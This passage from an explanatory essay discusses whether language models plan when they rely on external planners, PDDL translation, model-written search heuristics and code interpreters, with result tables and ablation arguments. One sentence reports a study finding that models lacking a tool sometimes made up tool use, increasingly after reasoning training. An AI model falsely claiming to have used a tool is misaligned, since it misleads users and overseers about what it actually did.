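| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers that the robot climbs) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

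GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 problems alone and 97 with the planner. Without a translated example, the two together solved none. The planner also found lower-cost plans. When a home robot had to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can, GPT-4's plan sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner's route dealt with the can on the way, at a cost of 22.

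People supplied this system's domain file, which gives the preconditions and effects of every action and is the transition function T. Liu and colleagues also assume that something other than the model decides when to call the planner. So the model did not have to describe the actions, search for a plan or determine when to use the planner.

Cao and colleagues describe similar systems that use general-purpose solvers instead, translating travel requests and other problems with many constraints into formulas.

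### What a translation has to get right

Language models can now translate goals alone into PDDL fairly reliably. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. Each model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

A complete problem file is harder to generate, and its mistakes can be hard to notice. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn that a file can be readable and solvable but describe the wrong problem. The planner then returns a correct plan for that wrong problem. VAL, the standard plan checker, accepts the plan because it uses the same faulty file to check it.

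Rosa and colleagues had the model correct its files using reports from a planner, the plan validator VAL, and a second model call that compared each file with the original description. They compared the accepted files with reference files that the model never saw. Accepted files often failed this comparison, especially on problems involving time or quantities, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. The comparison may overstate the errors, since in many domains it requires a file to use the same facts as the reference and could reject a different description that works just as well.

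Even a model that only writes the problem file needs some idea of what the actions do, because that determines which facts matter. The missing fact about b1 matters because the robot can pick up a block from the table only if the file lists the block as being on the table. Most of LLM+P's failures came from omissions like this. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner had no way to move the robots.

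If the model also writes the domain file, it has to describe the actions correctly. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) lists typical mistakes, such as a model using both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same fact. Suppose painting a tile deletes "tile-clear", while moving onto a tile requires "tile-free". The planner will then let the robot move onto wet paint, and further search won't reveal the mistake because it uses the same faulty description.

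### Writing part of the planner

A classical planner usually guides its search with a heuristic, a formula that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Experts have designed heuristics that work in any domain. Corrêa and colleagues had language models write Python heuristics tailored to each of eight competition domains.

The prompt contained the domain file, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model wrote 25 candidate heuristics per domain. The researchers tried them on training tasks and used the best one for all 90 test tasks in that domain. The search always expands the state with the lowest heuristic estimate. Any plan it returns is valid because the search program computes what each action does, so a bad heuristic only slows the search.

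DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld is short. For each block that is not where the goal requires it to be, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the Sussman anomaly, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If we count one move from place to place as a single step, the rule gives these estimates:

| State | For A | For B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 |
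| After moving C to the table | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After moving C onto B | 1 | 1 + 2 | 4 |
| After moving B onto C | 1 + 4 | 0 | 5 |

The search therefore correctly begins by moving C to the table. Putting B onto C achieves half the goal but gets the worst estimate, because it puts a second block above A. The rule reflects the constraint that a block can't move until every block on top of it has moved.

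R1's heuristic for Spanner assigns the nearest available spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if a nut has none. The penalty steers the search away from states with too few spanners for the nuts, before an agent takes any real action.

The next table compares heuristics within the same Python planner, so only the source of the estimates changes.

| Source of the heuristic | Tasks solved out of 720 |
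|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, a model with 14 billion parameters | 214 |
| FF, a widely used general heuristic | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 283 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 296 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 305 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 373 |

R1's heuristics also solved more tasks than the best general heuristic did in a much faster C++ planner (324), and about as many as a method that learns from solved examples (371). In Spanner they solved 70 of 90 tasks, while every general heuristic solved 30. They did no better than FF in Sokoban (30 tasks against 31) and worse in Floortile (4 against 10). R1's training data may have included discussions of these domains, because the domains date from 2023 or earlier. Still, its code had to work on tasks far larger than the samples.

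Models can write other parts of a planner too. Corrêa and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the model programs the transition function and the goal test. If both are correct, an ordinary search can find a plan, but a person has to intervene when they are wrong. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends model-written heuristics to numeric problems, and the resulting planners often match the best specialised ones.

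### Puzzles with a code interpreter

Critics objected that the reasoning models tested in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* had no tools. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) attribute the models' collapse on hard puzzles to this restriction and call it an "agentic gap". The Decoder reports that models with tools solved harder puzzles in the three researchers' tests.

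Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave ordinary and reasoning models three kinds of help with the same puzzles. In the first, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In the second, the model wrote a program and then worked through it itself. In the third, the model recorded the state of the puzzle on a scratchpad so that it could continue its answer in a later call.

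With suitable tools, reasoning models consistently beat their ordinary counterparts and solved River Crossing and Blocksworld puzzles that they had previously failed. Some puzzles still defeated both kinds of model. Song and colleagues therefore reject the view that the models' reasoning is an illusion. But a model can succeed with Python without searching for anything. A program for River Crossing could look like this:

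```
state:   who is on each bank, and where the boat is
moves:   every group that fits in the boat
allowed: no actor is with someone else's agent
         unless their own agent is there too
goal:    everyone is on the far bank
search:  try all states one move away, then two moves away, and so on
```

The first four lines require an understanding of the puzzle. The last is a textbook method, which the computer carries out. Success therefore shows that the model can describe the actions correctly and choose a suitable method, but not that it can look ahead. A model that failed Apple's tests may still be able to describe the puzzles.

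Even the description can go wrong, as it often did when Qwen3.5-27B wrote programs to list the possible states of planning problems.

*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that models need tools for tasks that require more than roughly 19 to 31 exact steps. This can't be a general limit, since GPT-5 wrote a correct elevator plan of 1,729 steps without tools. But for long calculations, code uses far less compute and is more reliable.

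### Whose plan is it?

The objection that the language model outsources its planning is strongest against LLM+P. A person wrote down what the actions do, and GPT-4 translated an English description of the problem into the planner's input format. The planner then predicted the actions' results, compared sequences and made sure that the chosen one reached the goal. Someone with no idea how to solve the problem could do the same translation, and the planner would return the same plan. On this view, the combined system plans but the model does not. When GPT-4 had to find the plans itself, it failed 116 of 140 problems.

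The same criticism applies to the other tools. In ReAct, the environment computes the next state. When a model writes heuristics for a search program, the program computes the next state and also guarantees that the plan is valid.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known reply in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argued that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking inside the head, we should count it as part of the thinking. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. By the same argument, if we would credit a network with planning when it runs a search in its activations, we should also credit it when the search runs on another processor.

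Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, not that Otto's brain remembers the address. By the same argument, the planner in LLM+P is part of a larger agent that plans, but this doesn't show that the network itself plans. The critics already accept that the combined system plans, so much of the disagreement is about whether "the model" means the network or everything connected to it.

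People who plan on paper are still doing the planning themselves. Song and colleagues point out that it would be impractical to expect people to solve very long puzzles entirely in their heads. The comparison works well for a scratchpad or a written trace, which stores intermediate results while the model does the work. A classical planner also does the searching, so using one is less like writing on paper and more like asking a colleague for the answer.

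Critics of Clark and Chalmers, such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that being connected to a thinking system does not make something part of that system. For language models, the most useful versions of this reply concern reliability, control and who built the tool.

Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts what it contains, but a model can lose access to a planner when its settings change, and it may not handle the loss well. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that models with no suitable tool sometimes made up tool use, and did so more often after training in reasoning. This objection is weaker for commercial agents that can always run code.

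The model's control over the process varies more between systems. In LLM+P, the sequence of steps is fixed, and GPT-4 never decides whether a planner would help or whether the planner's answer makes sense. An agent that chooses to write a search program, notices that the output breaks a rule and corrects the program deserves much more credit for the plan, because it made decisions about how to solve the problem, even if it didn't carry out the search.

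Who built the tool matters less than it first appears. People who learn long multiplication from others still do the multiplying themselves, and a person who writes a chess program does not choose its moves. A model that writes a solver therefore deserves credit for knowing how the actions work, but not for every plan the solver finds. R1's rule for Blocksworld is good evidence that R1 understands the actions there.

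This matters to someone who wants to know what the model will do when a problem doesn't fit the planner's language or the planner is missing, but not to someone who only needs a plan, as long as the system works.

### Removing, corrupting or swapping the tool

Experiments can settle more about whether a model plans than definitions of planning can. GPT-4 solved 97 problems with the planner in LLM+P and 24 without it, so most of its success depended on the planner. The same test on a newer model would probably show a smaller gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition tasks without a planner than the best planner did. Removing a tool can also understate a model's ability if the model learned to rely on the tool and was never trained without it. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that the models' own reasoning became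 shallower, and less coherent the more often they called a tool.

Corrupting the tool's answer would test whether a model can check a plan. An experimenter could change one move in the planner's solution so that it puts a block on top of a covered one. LLM+P has no step for checking the plan, so it would translate the faulty version into English. A model that spotted the illegal move would have to know what the actions require, even if it could not have found the plan itself.

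Replacing a tool's output with output from another problem tests whether the model uses what the tool returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes interventions on six models that call tools to examine images. In some cases, the model's answer did not depend on what the tool returned. In others, the model used the result but planned its tool calls poorly. A minority of cases produced most of the improvement in scores, so a higher average with tools does not show that the tools usually helped.

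Finally, an experimenter can keep the tool and swap the model. If a much weaker model does just as well, most of the success comes from the tool. In the heuristics experiment, replacing R1 with its 14-billion-parameter version cut the number of solved tasks from 373 to 214, fewer than the search solved with the standard heuristic. The search program was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the heuristics the models wrote.
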